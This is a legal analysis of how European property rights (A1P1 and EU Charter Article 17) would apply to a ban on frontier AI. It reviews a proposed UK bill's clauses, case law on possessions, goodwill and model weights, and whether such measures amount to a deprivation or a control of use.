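# Property rights and proportionality review of a UK or EU ban on frontier AI

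## The property guarantees and the bans now proposed

A frontier AI ban is a law that prohibits developing, and in some versions deploying, AI systems above a stated level of capability, risk or computing power. "Frontier" is the industry's term for the most advanced models at any given time. The companies that build them own or rent data centres full of specialised chips, sign long contracts for electricity and cloud computing, and produce trained models, which are stored as very large files of numbers called weights. A ban would reduce the value of much of what these companies hold and make some of it worthless.

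In Europe the owners could sue the state over that loss, and two texts would matter most. Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights (A1P1) binds the states that have ratified the protocol, including the UK. Article 17 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU's institutions, and its member states when they implement EU law. No European court has ruled on a frontier AI ban, so how these texts would apply to one must be inferred from cases about other kinds of property.

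### What the two texts protect

A1P1 has two paragraphs, which are reprinted in full in the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1* (2025), a case-law digest maintained by the court's registry. The first entitles every "natural or legal person" to the peaceful enjoyment of their possessions. Companies are legal persons, so an AI developer can rely on the article. The same paragraph lets a state take possessions away only in the public interest and under conditions set by national law and the general principles of international law. The second preserves the state's power to pass laws it considers necessary to control the use of property in the general interest, or to collect taxes and penalties.

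The European Court of Human Rights (the Strasbourg court) reads three rules into this wording. It set them out in *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982), a case about Stockholm owners whose land was subject for years to expropriation permits that the city never used.

- Peaceful enjoyment is the general rule. It covers interferences that fit neither of the more specific rules, as the unused permits in *Sporrong* did.
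- Deprivation means loss of ownership, or of everything that ownership amounts to in practice.
- Control of use means a rule that limits what owners may do with property they keep.

The court treats deprivation and control of use as particular ways of interfering with peaceful enjoyment, and interprets both in the light of the general rule. In both cases it looks for a fair balance between the general interest and the owner's rights. The classification still matters, mainly because the court normally expects a state to compensate the owner for a deprivation but often accepts a control of use without compensation.

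Read literally, the paragraph on control of use would give owners very little protection. In *Marckx v. Belgium* (1979), which its guide quotes, the European Court of Human Rights said the paragraph made states the "sole judges" of whether a law controlling the use of property was necessary. The court no longer defers to states to that degree. It now reviews these laws for fair balance too, though it leaves national authorities wide latitude.

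The reference to international law could matter more in an AI case than it usually does. In *James and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1986), the court held that the general principles of international law protect foreigners whose property is taken, but not a state's own nationals. Several of the companies a British ban would affect, including Google DeepMind, have American parents, but a subsidiary incorporated in London would have to explain why it counts as foreign.

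Article 17 follows the same pattern as A1P1. Everyone has the right to own, use, dispose of and bequeath their lawfully acquired possessions. The state may deprive them of those possessions only in the public interest and under conditions set by law, and legislation may regulate the use of property so far as the general interest requires. Unlike A1P1, the text of Article 17 also requires fair compensation, paid in good time, for any deprivation, and protects intellectual property in a separate sentence.

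A1P1 does not mention compensation, but its protection is closer to that of Article 17 of the Charter than the text suggests. The Strasbourg court has derived an expectation of compensation for deprivations from the fair balance test, and the Charter gives rights that correspond to Convention rights at least the same meaning and scope. But Article 17 expressly promises compensation only for deprivation, so an owner who keeps the chips but loses permission to train frontier models on them cannot rely on that wording alone.

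### Which court applies which text

A UK claim would start in the domestic courts under the Human Rights Act 1998, which gives effect to A1P1 in national law. The Act requires judges to take account of Strasbourg rulings and to read legislation compatibly with Convention rights so far as they can. The Act also makes it unlawful for a public authority, such as a minister, to act incompatibly with those rights.

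If the ban is in an Act of Parliament that cannot be read compatibly with Convention rights, however, a court can do no more than make a declaration of incompatibility. The Act stays in force, ministers and Parliament decide whether to change it, and the claimant gets no damages. A court can quash a minister's decision under the Act, and may award damages, unless the Act left the minister no choice. The available remedies would therefore depend largely on which parts of the ban Parliament wrote into the Act and which it left to ministers.

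A claimant must exhaust effective domestic remedies before applying to the Strasbourg court, and then has four months to apply. The claimant need not first seek a declaration of incompatibility, which the court has not regarded as an effective remedy (*Burden v. the United Kingdom*, 2008). The court cannot strike down a British statute, but it can find a violation and order the state to pay. A developer complaining that an Act of Parliament provides no compensation would probably have to seek it in Strasbourg.

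The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, is the final authority on Article 17. National courts apply the article and refer doubtful points to the Court of Justice. A company can also challenge an EU measure directly in the EU's General Court if the measure affects it closely enough, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice.

Article 17 of the Charter would probably apply, alongside A1P1, to a ban by one member state acting alone. The Charter binds member states only when they are implementing EU law, but the Court of Justice interprets that condition broadly. In *Pfleger* (2014), a case about Austrian gambling machines, it held that a state is implementing EU law when it relies on an exception in EU law to justify a restriction on free movement. A French or Dutch ban would restrict the cross-border supply of AI services, so the state would probably have to rely on such an exception.

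The Charter does not help an owner in Britain, because the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 removed it from general UK law. It keeps only a residual role through the Withdrawal Agreement, chiefly in Northern Ireland. A claim against a Westminster ban would therefore rest on A1P1.

### The ASI Security Bill

The most developed British proposal is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (the ASI Security Bill). ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, drafted it. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, a short notice on the group's website, the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg supported the work. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, introduced the Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026.

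The clause numbers used here come from ControlAI's undated draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Wording and numbering may differ in the version Parliament prints, but the two seem close on the main points. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a law firm's account of the Bill as introduced, describes the same definition, controls on precursors, new offences carrying large fines or imprisonment, and a duty to seek a worldwide ban. Its quotation of the definition differs from the draft by one word, with "capability" where the draft has "capabilities".

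Clause 3 defines an artificial superintelligence (ASI) system as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition includes no threshold of computing power and no comparison with human intelligence. On its own, it might affect few existing assets.

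The draft reaches further because it also covers "precursors". Clause 5 requires the Secretary of State, here the Home Secretary, to list four precursor skills: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring financial resources, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the AI system can exercise it without meaningful human direction. Clause 7 makes it an offence to engage, intentionally or with reckless disregard of the risk, in activities designed to develop an ASI system or to "facilitate" its development. Facilitation includes work designed to materially improve a precursor skill.

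As drafted, clause 7 would cover a company that trains a model to break into networks autonomously so that customers can test their defences, even though the company neither has nor wants a superintelligence. Under the clause, it is also no defence to a charge of intentional development that the work was meant to bring benefits, followed a voluntary safety code, or was a by-product of other research.

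Clause 14 creates a separate offence of intentionally pursuing a "precursor accelerant", and clause 6 requires the Home Secretary to specify automated AI research as one. This covers AI systems that carry out a substantial part of AI research, from choosing hypotheses to training models and designing chips, with "material autonomy". Under the draft, a system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims or methods of the work and no person has approved them before each material stage. A laboratory that lets AI research agents choose and run their own experiments would have to stop or change how it works, but it could keep the agents if people signed off every stage.

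The penalties matter as much to property law as the prohibitions. An individual who commits an offence under clause 7 faces up to life imprisonment, and a company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Under clause 17 the court must also order forfeiture of every relevant item used in or produced by the development, training, testing or operation of an ASI system. These items include model weights, datasets, source code, hardware and research records, together with all copies. They are then destroyed, unless the court needs particular items kept as evidence or for an investigation.

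The duty to forfeit in clause 17 could be too broad, because it applies to an item whoever owns it. If a convicted developer had rented its chips from a cloud company, the duty would seem to cover those chips, and the draft makes no provision for hearing the cloud company. The duty could also be too narrow. Clause 18 extends the clause 17 penalties to automated AI research, but an item can be forfeited only if it is linked to "an ASI system". A company convicted of automating research that had not led to such a system could argue that there was nothing to forfeit.

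The Home Secretary can also act without a conviction. Under clause 26, they may issue a suspension notice to anyone they reasonably believe has broken the law or is likely to, if carrying on creates a material risk of contributing to an ASI system. The notice can stop an activity or the use of named equipment for whatever period it specifies, with no maximum. Clause 29 applies even to people who have done nothing wrong. If a precursor skill in a company's system is approaching a level that threatens national security, the Home Secretary may issue an emergency direction to stop the activity or switch off the equipment. A direction lasts up to six months, and the Home Secretary can renew it any number of times but must give Parliament reasons each time.

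The draft addresses proportionality in places. Before giving an emergency direction, the Home Secretary must consider its effect on lawful activities and whether a less restrictive measure would be enough. Clause 13 obliges developers to take precautions against improving precursor skills. It requires the burden on each developer to be proportionate to the risk, and requires the government to show Parliament why the precautions go no further than necessary. Suspension notices and the prohibitions in clauses 7 and 14 carry no such conditions.

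Under clause 40, the whole Act would come into force three months after Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval that turns a bill into law. The draft has no other transition period, no exemption for systems already built and no scheme for winding a business down. Clause 23 provides for a self-reporting regime for companies that commit an offence by accident, but allows six months from Royal Assent to create it, so the offences could apply for up to three months before the protection does.

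No clause provides compensation, whether for destroyed hardware, an idle data centre or a business that has to close. Clause 38 exempts activity carried out wholly outside the UK, so owners would remain free to act elsewhere. Chips that a company can sell or ship abroad would keep some of their value, and model weights might too, if the company can lawfully move them in time.

### Where the Bill stands

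Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech proposing a new law. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principle, was set for 13 November. But Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a 19 November debate secured by the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. If that is right, MPs did not debate the Bill on 13 November, and it has yet to pass its second reading.

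The Bill is unlikely to become law in any case. Bills from individual MPs seldom pass without government support, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose them to raise awareness. On the day Sobel introduced the Bill, the government said that it would not back it because a ban was not the "right approach" (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to change course. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, written before he introduced the Bill, Sobel accepted that it might not bring about an international agreement but argued that it would force the government to face the threat.

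The refusal does not rule out narrower measures. Figueiredo reports that the government is exploring targeted action on national security risks. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told the chair of the Commons business committee in a letter of 23 September that the government was keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This principle is not yet a prohibition, but a government defending a later ban in court could cite it as evidence of the public interest the ban serves.

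Owners could also use the critics' objection that a ban could not be enforced. When the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence in January 2026, the crossbench peer Lord Tarassenko said he thought one would be unenforceable (Hansard, 2026). If a ban cannot be enforced, it achieves less, so the state has less public benefit to weigh against the owners' loss.

### The kill switch amendment and the EU

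Sobel has also proposed a smaller measure, a "kill switch" amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the Secretary of State order UK data centres to shut down, as a last resort, in an AI security or operational emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, more than ten MPs from several parties support the proposal. In his PoliticsHome article, Sobel urged the Lords to take the amendment forward in the autumn, which suggests that the Commons had not adopted it. The amendment would not prohibit any development. A shutdown would impose costs on data-centre operators and their customers for as long as it lasted, and many of them may have no connection with the AI system that caused the emergency.

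According to Pinsent Masons, ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. One example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders was expected to introduce in the United States. An EU ban would have to begin differently, because the European Commission has a near-monopoly on proposing EU legislation. The European Parliament, or a million citizens acting together, can only ask the Commission to propose a law.

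An EU ban would build on the AI Act of 2024, which already forbids particular practices, such as some forms of social scoring, and lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. The Act does not prohibit developing models above a given level of capability. A ban that did so would most naturally be a new regulation or an amendment to the Act. Either would apply directly in all 27 member states, and owners could challenge it under Article 17.

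## Which of an AI developer's assets are protected

An owner who challenges any of these bans must first show that it affects a possession. A1P1 does not define the word, and the European Court of Human Rights gives it a meaning that does not depend on how national law labels an asset. Any existing asset with economic value counts, and so does a claim with a sufficient legal basis. Physical goods qualify, as do intangible assets such as shares, patents and debts owed under a court judgment. For intangible assets, according to the court's guide, judges consider whether the claimant's legal position carries financial rights and so has economic value.

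The claimant has to establish what right it holds under national law, and the Strasbourg court gives weight to a national court's recognition of that right. But a claimant without formal title can sometimes still have a possession. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the court accepted that a man had a possession in a home he had built without permission. This flexibility could help a developer argue that its model weights are possessions, since weights fit the traditional categories of property badly.

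### Existing assets and future income

A1P1 protects what people already have and gives them no right to acquire more. Future income becomes a possession only when the claimant has earned it or has an enforceable claim to it. This rule excludes much of what an AI developer would lose, because investors value these companies largely for what they expect future models to earn.

A "legitimate expectation" of obtaining an asset can also count as a possession. Under the leading case, *Kopecký v. Slovakia* (2004), the expectation must be more concrete than a mere hope, and it must rest on a legal provision or a legal act, such as a judicial decision, that bears on the property. Kopecký wanted back the gold and silver coins that the Communist authorities had confiscated from his father. The restitution law required him to show where the coins were, and because he could not do so, the court held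 that he had no possession. In *Pine Valley Developments v. Ireland* (1991), companies had bought land in reliance on planning permission that the authority could not revoke, and the court treated the permission as part of their property.

An AI developer would struggle to find a similar permission. The court held in *Bata* (2008), a Czech restitution case, that favourable political statements are not enough to create a legitimate expectation. The British government's refusal to back the ASI Security Bill therefore gives nobody a protected expectation that there will never be a ban. The case closest to the industry is *UAB AmberCore DC and UAB Arcus Novus v. Lithuania* (2023), in which the authorities cited national security in refusing two companies a permit to build a data centre. The Strasbourg court found no legitimate expectation because the national courts had rejected the companies'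 reading of the law.

### Goodwill

Goodwill, the value of an established clientele, is hard to classify because a business already has it and can often sell it, but a buyer pays for it in the hope of future profits.

The Strasbourg court first protected a professional clientele as a possession in *Van Marle and Others v. the Netherlands* (1986). Four Dutchmen had practised as accountants since around 1950. A new law then restricted the title to registered practitioners, and the boards that ran the register interviewed the men, judged them insufficiently competent and refused to register them. The court reasoned that the men had built up a clientele by their own work, that this clientele was an asset and therefore a possession, and that the refusal had reduced its value. The men still lost, because the court thought the law struck a fair balance.

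Two of the eighteen judges, Sir Vincent Evans and Gersing, thought A1P1 should not have applied. They pointed out that many kinds of laws incidentally affect the goodwill of a business, and said states should not have to justify each of them as an interference with property. Their worry is reasonable for a frontier AI ban, which could reduce the goodwill of cloud companies, chip designers and consultants as well as developers. But the majority's view has prevailed, and the court has since applied it to companies, including Hungarian schoolbook distributors.

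The court has limited how much goodwill A1P1 protects. In *Denimark Limited and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2000), twelve gun businesses complained about the 1997 handgun ban. One of them, the distributor Viking Arms, estimated that it had lost £2 million in goodwill and £445,000 a year in future profit. The court confirmed that the principles on goodwill apply to commercial businesses as well as professional practices. But where the claimed fall in value was calculated from future income, the court treated the complaint as one about lost future income, which A1P1 does not cover.

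That distinction is difficult to apply, since most buyers would price a business by its expected income. The English Court of Appeal set out a more workable version in *Department for Energy and Climate Change and Breyer Group PLC and Others* (2015), usually called *Breyer*. In October 2011 the government proposed to halve the subsidy rate for new solar panel installations, and to move the deadline for getting the old rate from the following April to a date six weeks away. It never carried out the proposal, which the courts found would have been unlawful. The solar companies said that the announcement alone had destroyed much of their business, and claimed about £195 million.

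The judges asked whether the goodwill had been built up in the past and had a value at the time of the interference. It helps the claimant if the business could sell the goodwill, and if its accounts allow future cash flows to be capitalised, meaning converted into a present sum. One claimant, Homesun, had customers at every stage of signing up:

- It had sent out 5,703 leases that customers had not yet signed. The trial judge called these "a hope and no more".
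- Customers had signed another 1,774, but Homesun had not. To the extent that these were not yet binding, the judge thought they looked more like lost future income.
- Both sides had signed 1,974, though Homesun had yet to install the panels. These were part of its marketable goodwill, and so a possession, if the goodwill could be capitalised.

The companies appealed for a wider definition and failed. Signed contracts are protected because they are the product of a business's past work (law report, headnote). Being the preferred bidder for a contract, or having a reasonable prospect of winning it, made no difference (UK Human Rights Blog, 2015). The trial judge had also refused to let legitimate expectation make up for the lack of a signed contract, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Successful A1P1 claims by photovoltaics* (2014).

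This approach protects an AI developer's signed contracts with business customers but not deals under negotiation. Much of the industry's revenue falls between the two. Monthly subscribers can cancel, and software companies that pay for a model by usage have often made no commitment for the next year. In a 1995 decision about Greek customs agents, the former European Commission of Human Rights, which then filtered cases for the court, held that a volume of business with no guaranteed turnover was not a possession. A developer would do better to argue, with accounts as evidence, that its existing customer base is goodwill it could sell today. It is uncertain how far a court would accept this for customers who can leave at any time.

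### Chips, data centres and leases

Physical assets such as chips, servers, land and buildings are clearly possessions of whoever owns them. Any value they keep after a ban affects how serious the interference is, but not whether A1P1 applies.

Many developers rent their chips, however. The court has treated leases as possessions, for example in *Stretch v. the United Kingdom* (2003), and possessions also include contractual rights against a particular person. If a developer has reserved capacity from a cloud company, its rights under that contract are therefore a possession, separate from the cloud company's possession of the chips. If a court ordered the forfeiture of rented chips under the ASI Security Bill, both companies could have a claim. A signed order for undelivered chips should also count as a possession, because it is an enforceable contract.

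### Intellectual property and model weights

The protection of intellectual property is also settled in principle. The Strasbourg court has accepted patents, copyright and trade marks as possessions, and Article 17 expressly protects intellectual property. Izyumenko (2026) reports in *The European Court of Human Rights and Intellectual Property* that the court has found violations of these rights more regularly since 2019. A developer's source code is ordinarily a copyright work, so it should easily qualify as a possession.

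*Anheuser-Busch Inc. v. Portugal* (2007) is the most helpful case on less familiar assets. The American brewer applied in 1981 to register "Budweiser" as a trade mark in Portugal. A Czech brewery had a competing claim to the name, which a later treaty between Portugal and Czechoslovakia protected, and the Portuguese courts eventually refused the registration. A first panel of Strasbourg judges held that the American brewer had no possession, because its right depended on a registration that never became final. The Grand Chamber, the court's most senior formation, disagreed because Portuguese law allowed applicants to sell or license the application itself, and an application for a famous brand could be worth a lot of money. The company still lost, because the court found no interference in how the national judges had resolved a dispute between two private parties.

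Trade secrets are less certain to be protected as property. EU and UK law protect secret information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. But the EU Trade Secrets Directive is not meant to create an exclusive right, so it is unclear whether a trade secret is "intellectual property" under Article 17. English courts have also traditionally been reluctant to treat information as property. A1P1 partly avoids these problems because its meaning of "possession" does not depend on how national law classifies an asset. In *Veolia v Nottinghamshire County Council* (2010), a case about a waste contract, the Court of Appeal treated valuable confidential commercial information as falling within A1P1.

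No European court has decided whether model weights, the most valuable thing many developers make, are a possession. Izyumenko notes that the Strasbourg court has little experience with the technology involved in modern intellectual property disputes, including AI-generated content.

The main difficulty is that model weights may not belong to any recognised kind of property. Copyright is doubtful because a training algorithm, not a person, sets the numbers. In the UK, the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that a digital thing can be personal property even if it fits neither of the two traditional categories. But the Act does not list what qualifies, and weights, which can be copied perfectly any number of times, are a harder case than a bitcoin, which only one person can spend.

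However, weights have most of the features that persuaded the Grand Chamber in *Anheuser-Busch* to treat a trade mark application as a possession. A developer can license or sell them, and they can be worth a great deal. The court has also accepted an exclusive right to use internet domain names as a possession (*Paeffgen v. Germany*, 2007), so an asset does not have to be old or tangible. It would be odd to protect a trade mark application but not a working model that a company relies on for its income. A court would probably accept secret weights as a possession, whether as confidential information or as an asset in their own right.

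The argument is weaker for developers that publish their weights. The weights are no longer secret, and competitors can use them too. These developers may have to rely on their contracts, brand and customers.

Governments could raise another objection under Article 17, which covers only "lawfully acquired" possessions. If a developer trained its model on pirated books, a government might argue that the weights were not lawfully acquired. It is unclear whether that is right, since the developer made the weights itself and the wrong was done to the books' authors. Governments could make the same argument about any model with a disputed training set.

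### Unfinished training runs, future models and missing licences

A training run can take months, during which developers save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints. A checkpoint is an existing file, and if the developer could sell or use it on the day of the ban, the reasoning on finished weights should apply to it. The Grand Chamber has protected a trade mark application, which is also an unfinished right. But money already spent on electricity and staff is not itself an asset, and the profit that the finished model might have made is future income. The value of an unfinished model could matter more than whether it counts as a possession.

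Models that a company has only planned are the assets most clearly excluded from protection. They resemble the leases that Homesun had sent out but nobody had signed. This matters because a ban on development is aimed mainly at future models. The developer's best claim would be for the assets it bought or built to develop those models, and it could not recover the value of its plans by listing them as goodwill.

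Developers also lack a licence, which claimants in many of the older cases had. The Strasbourg court treats a licence to run a business as a possession and its withdrawal as an interference, as it did with a Swedish restaurant's permit to serve alcohol in *Tre Traktörer v. Sweden* (1989) and an internet provider's licences in *Megadat.com v. Moldova* (2008). In the UK and the EU, a company generally needs no licence to develop AI. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models but does not require them to get permission before training one. A ban would therefore end a general freedom rather than revoke a licence, so these cases apply only by analogy.

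The Dutch government made a similar point in *Van Marle*, arguing that the accountants had merely been free to use an unregulated title. The majority did not need to decide whether that freedom was property, because it relied on the accountants' clientele. An AI developer should likewise point to particular assets instead of claiming a right to do research. If a state introduced licensing first and a ban later, developers who met the licence's conditions would gain a possession they do not have today. In *Eólica de S. Julião v. Portugal* (2024), a wind-farm company had no possession in its operating licence because it had not supplied the noise study on which the licence depended.

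### Who can bring the claim

A company can bring a claim under A1P1 whoever owns it and wherever it is based. Anheuser-Busch, an American corporation, brought its complaint against Portugal. A US developer that owns chips in a British data centre could therefore rely on A1P1 directly, as could the British subsidiary of a US group.

Shareholders are in a much weaker position. A share is a possession, so they can complain if the state cancels their shares or dilutes their votes, but normally not if a measure against the company makes the shares worth less. In *Agrotexim and Others v. Greece* (1995), companies that together owned about half of a Greek brewery objected to the city of Athens's plans for the brewery's land, and the court refused to treat them as victims. One reason for the rule is that shareholders may disagree, with each other or with the board, about whether the company's rights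 were infringed and how to respond.

The Grand Chamber confirmed the rule in *Albert and Others v. Hungary* (2020). The state had placed two banks under outside supervision, and shareholders complained that they had lost control. The court found that the effect on their own rights was incidental. Collectively they held a majority of the votes, so they could have made the banks sue. It recognises two exceptions:

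- The company and its owners may be so closely identified that separating them would be artificial, as with a sole owner or a small family firm.
- The company may be unable to bring the claim itself, for instance because a state-appointed administrator will not act. The shareholders have to prove this.

If a British ban reduced the value of their shares, a pension fund invested in Alphabet, Google's parent company, would have no claim, but the founder and sole owner of a small AI start-up probably would. The same limits apply in British courts, because the Human Rights Act uses the Convention's definition of a victim.

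The first exception is a poor fit for a multinational with a properly managed British subsidiary, because the court devised it for small firms whose owner and business are hard to tell apart. A foreign parent that wholly owns such a subsidiary might still try to rely on the exception, because the parent could then invoke the protection for foreigners that the subsidiary may lack.

### Whether companies should have this protection

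Some scholars object to using a human rights treaty to protect the assets of large companies. In *The New Innovation Frontier?* (2008), the law professor Laurence Helfer acknowledged that such cases fit poorly with a treaty meant mainly to protect individuals' civil and political liberties, and that they take up the time of an overloaded court. The objection clearly has force here, because the claimants would include some of the world's richest companies, seeking protection from a law intended to keep people safe.

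A1P1 protects companies because it expressly covers every "natural or legal person". Helfer considered this beyond dispute, given the text and the drafters' intent. Article 17 protects "everyone", and the Court of Justice allows companies to rely on it.

Aurora Plomer's *Intellectual Property and the Human Rights of Companies in Europe* traces the phrase "legal persons" in the Convention's article on property to lawyers from the European Movement, a campaign for European unity. Their original draft would have let "corporate bodies" bring cases. Ministers removed those words, but the property article later covered companies as "legal persons". Plomer argues that many of the politicians who voted for it had in mind families whose homes and belongings the Nazis had seized, and did not clearly understand what the phrase would do. Others defend protecting companies on principle. Marius Emberland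 sees private property and free enterprise as part of the Convention's idea of a liberal state, while Peter Oliver says it would be wrong to treat companies less favourably than people.

Plomer's history is a good reason to doubt that the drafters meant to protect companies like today's AI developers. It is unlikely to change any judgment, because the treaty's wording covers companies and the court has applied it to them for decades. Critics would do better to argue for lighter review. Helfer proposed that in intellectual property disputes the court should find a violation only where a government has acted arbitrarily.

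## Control of use or deprivation

Once an owner has shown that a ban affects a possession, the court decides which of the three rules in A1P1 applies. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide, the court considers deprivation first, then control of use, and the general rule only if neither fits. Under all three rules, the measure must be lawful, serve the public interest and strike a fair balance.

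Whether a ban is a deprivation or a control of use matters mainly because the court presumes that a state should pay for a deprivation, normally an amount reasonably related to the property's value, but has no such presumption for a control of use, however large the loss. Suppose a ban cut the value of a developer's chips by £70 million. The government would have to justify paying nothing if a court treated the ban as a deprivation, whereas for a control of use the developer would in practice have to show why it was unfair to leave it with the loss.

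### Seized and forfeited property

In *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights assessed the destruction of a publisher's books under the rule on control of use, not the rule on deprivation. Richard Handyside had published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a handbook for schoolchildren that included a section on sex. In 1971 the police seized hundreds of copies and the matrix used to print them. The English courts convicted him under the obscenity laws and ordered the forfeiture of the books, which the authorities then destroyed.

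The seizure was a control of use because it was provisional. Handyside still owned the books and would have got them back if the courts had acquitted him. The forfeiture and destruction ended his ownership permanently, but the Strasbourg court put them under the paragraph on control of use too. It relied on a principle common to the law of all the member states, which allows the authorities to forfeit and destroy items whose use has been lawfully judged illicit and dangerous. One judge, Zekia, agreed with the result but thought the sentence on deprivation fitted better, reasoning that forfeiting and destroying a person's belongings deprives them of those belongings.

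Zekia's reading is closer to ordinary language, but the European Court of Human Rights has not adopted it. In *AGOSI v. the United Kingdom* (1986), it applied the majority's approach to an owner whom nobody had prosecuted. AGOSI, a German metal company, sold 1,500 Krugerrands (South African gold coins) worth about £120,000 to two men whose cheque later bounced. Under the contract, AGOSI owned the coins until it received full payment. Britain had banned the import of gold coins, and before the cheque bounced, customs officers at Dover found the Krugerrands hidden in the buyers' spare tyre. The High Court ordered the coins forfeited without considering whether AGOSI was innocent, and customs refused to return them.

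The Strasbourg court accepted that AGOSI had lost its property, but treated the forfeiture as a control of use because it was part of the procedure for controlling the use of gold coins in the UK. It found no violation, by six votes to one. The court required the procedure to let the authorities take reasonable account of the owner's fault or care, and to give the owner a reasonable opportunity to put its case. The British system met this condition because AGOSI could have asked a court to review the customs decision and had chosen not to.

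When a state takes property to enforce a prohibition, the court tends to classify the taking the same way as the prohibition. This helps a government defending the ASI Security Bill, which would use forfeiture to enforce its bans.

However, the European Court of Human Rights has since treated some confiscations as deprivations. According to its guide, it did so when states permanently confiscated property that someone other than the owner had used to commit an offence. The examples are a car used to smuggle migrants (*Andonoski*, 2015), a haulage company's lorry used for drug trafficking (*B.K.M. Lojistik*, 2017) and a boat used for illegal fishing (*Yaşar*, 2019).

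These cases are hard to reconcile with *AGOSI*, where other people had also used the owner's property to break the law. The difference may be that the coins were themselves the prohibited import, whereas the vehicles and the boat were lawful things that someone had put to an unlawful use. If so, chips that a convicted developer rented from a cloud company are more like the lorry than the coins.

### Looking behind appearances

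A state can also deprive an owner of property without formally taking it, so the Strasbourg court looks beyond the form of a measure to its actual effect on the owner.

The leading example is *Papamichalopoulos v. Greece* (1993). During the Greek dictatorship, the navy took over privately owned land and built a naval base there. No authority ever formally expropriated the land, so the owners still legally owned it. But they could not enter it, sell it, mortgage it, give it away or leave it to their heirs, and they had tried and failed to get a remedy. The court held that this amounted to expropriation.

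A large fall in value seldom amounts to de facto expropriation without something like the loss of control in *Papamichalopoulos*. The guide describes a Turkish case, *Aygun* (2011), in which a dam had reduced the value of some plots by 40% and of others by 100%. The court found a de facto expropriation, but the owner had also lost some physical access to the land.

*Fredin v. Sweden (No. 1)* (1991) is the closest of the classic cases to an AI ban, because the state stopped a profitable activity but left the owners in possession. Anders and Maria Fredin owned a gravel pit on a 27-hectare parcel south of Stockholm. The county authority revoked their permit to extract gravel to protect the natural environment. The Fredins' experts estimated the loss at about 28 to 31 million kronor, and one of them said the pit was now worth less than 1,000 kronor for property tax purposes.

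The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless classified the revocation as a control of use. The Fredins still owned the gravel and could decide what to do with the land and their company. They argued that the parcel had no other meaningful use, but the court refused to consider it in isolation. The family had separated the parcel from its other land solely for the gravel business, and the revocation did not directly affect the rest. The court also noted that Swedish law had increasingly restricted gravel extraction, so the Fredins could not measure their loss simply against what the old permit would have allowed.

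The court looked behind appearances in *Fredin* too, but to the owners' disadvantage. If an AI developer put its chips or model weights into a separate subsidiary and argued that the subsidiary had lost everything, a court would probably consider the wider business instead if the separation was a formality. The developer would have a better argument for a trained model that it could have sold on its own, because the model would already be a separate asset in the market.

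Other cases confirm that losing the most profitable use of property is usually not enough. The court has classified all of these as controls of use:

- rent controls
- the withdrawal of a restaurant's licence to serve alcohol
- a Hungarian law that created a state monopoly over the school book market, in which private distributors had been trading

In each case the owners kept something they could use or sell. If losing the best use of property counted as deprivation, the state would be presumed to owe compensation for many planning rules and safety standards.

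Even a complete loss of ownership can be a control of use if it results from general rules about how people use property. In *J.A. Pye (Oxford) Ltd v. the United Kingdom* (2007), two companies lost their land because someone had occupied it for twelve years and English law barred them from recovering it. According to Estates Gazette, the Grand Chamber classified the loss as a control of use because it came from general time limits on claims to land. *Pye* concerned a dispute between private owners, so a government could not rely on it too heavily to defend a law under which officials destroy property.

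### The measures in the ASI Security Bill

The table applies these cases to the five main measures in ControlAI's draft, splitting forfeiture by who owns the property. The last two rows cover stronger measures that are not in the draft.

| Measure | Likely classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Development ban (clause 7) | Control of use | Owners keep their chips and models and can put them to lawful uses |
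| Ban on automated AI research (clause 14) | Control of use | Companies can keep their AI agents if people approve each stage of the work |
| Suspension notice (clause 26) | Control of use, but doubtful if it lasts for years | The owner keeps the equipment, and the notice is temporary |
| Emergency direction (clause 29) | Control of use, but doubtful if the Home Secretary keeps renewing it | Each direction lasts six months at most |
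| Forfeiture and destruction of a convicted company's own property (clause 17) | Control of use | It enforces a prohibition, as in *Handyside* and *AGOSI* |
| Forfeiture and destruction of somebody else's property (clause 17) | Probably deprivation | The loss is permanent and the owner has committed no offence |
| Destruction of weights without any offence (not in the Bill) | Probably deprivation | The owner has nothing left, and no court has found any unlawful use |
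| Compulsory transfer to the state (not in the Bill) | Deprivation | The state acquires what the owner loses |

The ban on automated research is the easiest to classify, because it restricts a way of working and leaves the tools with their owner.

The development ban is nearly as clear a case of control of use for chips and data centres, because they can still run existing models or do scientific computing. The classification is less clear for a partly trained model intended mainly to improve a prohibited skill. The government would reply that the draft creates no offence of possessing such a model, so the developer could keep it and perhaps adapt it for something else.

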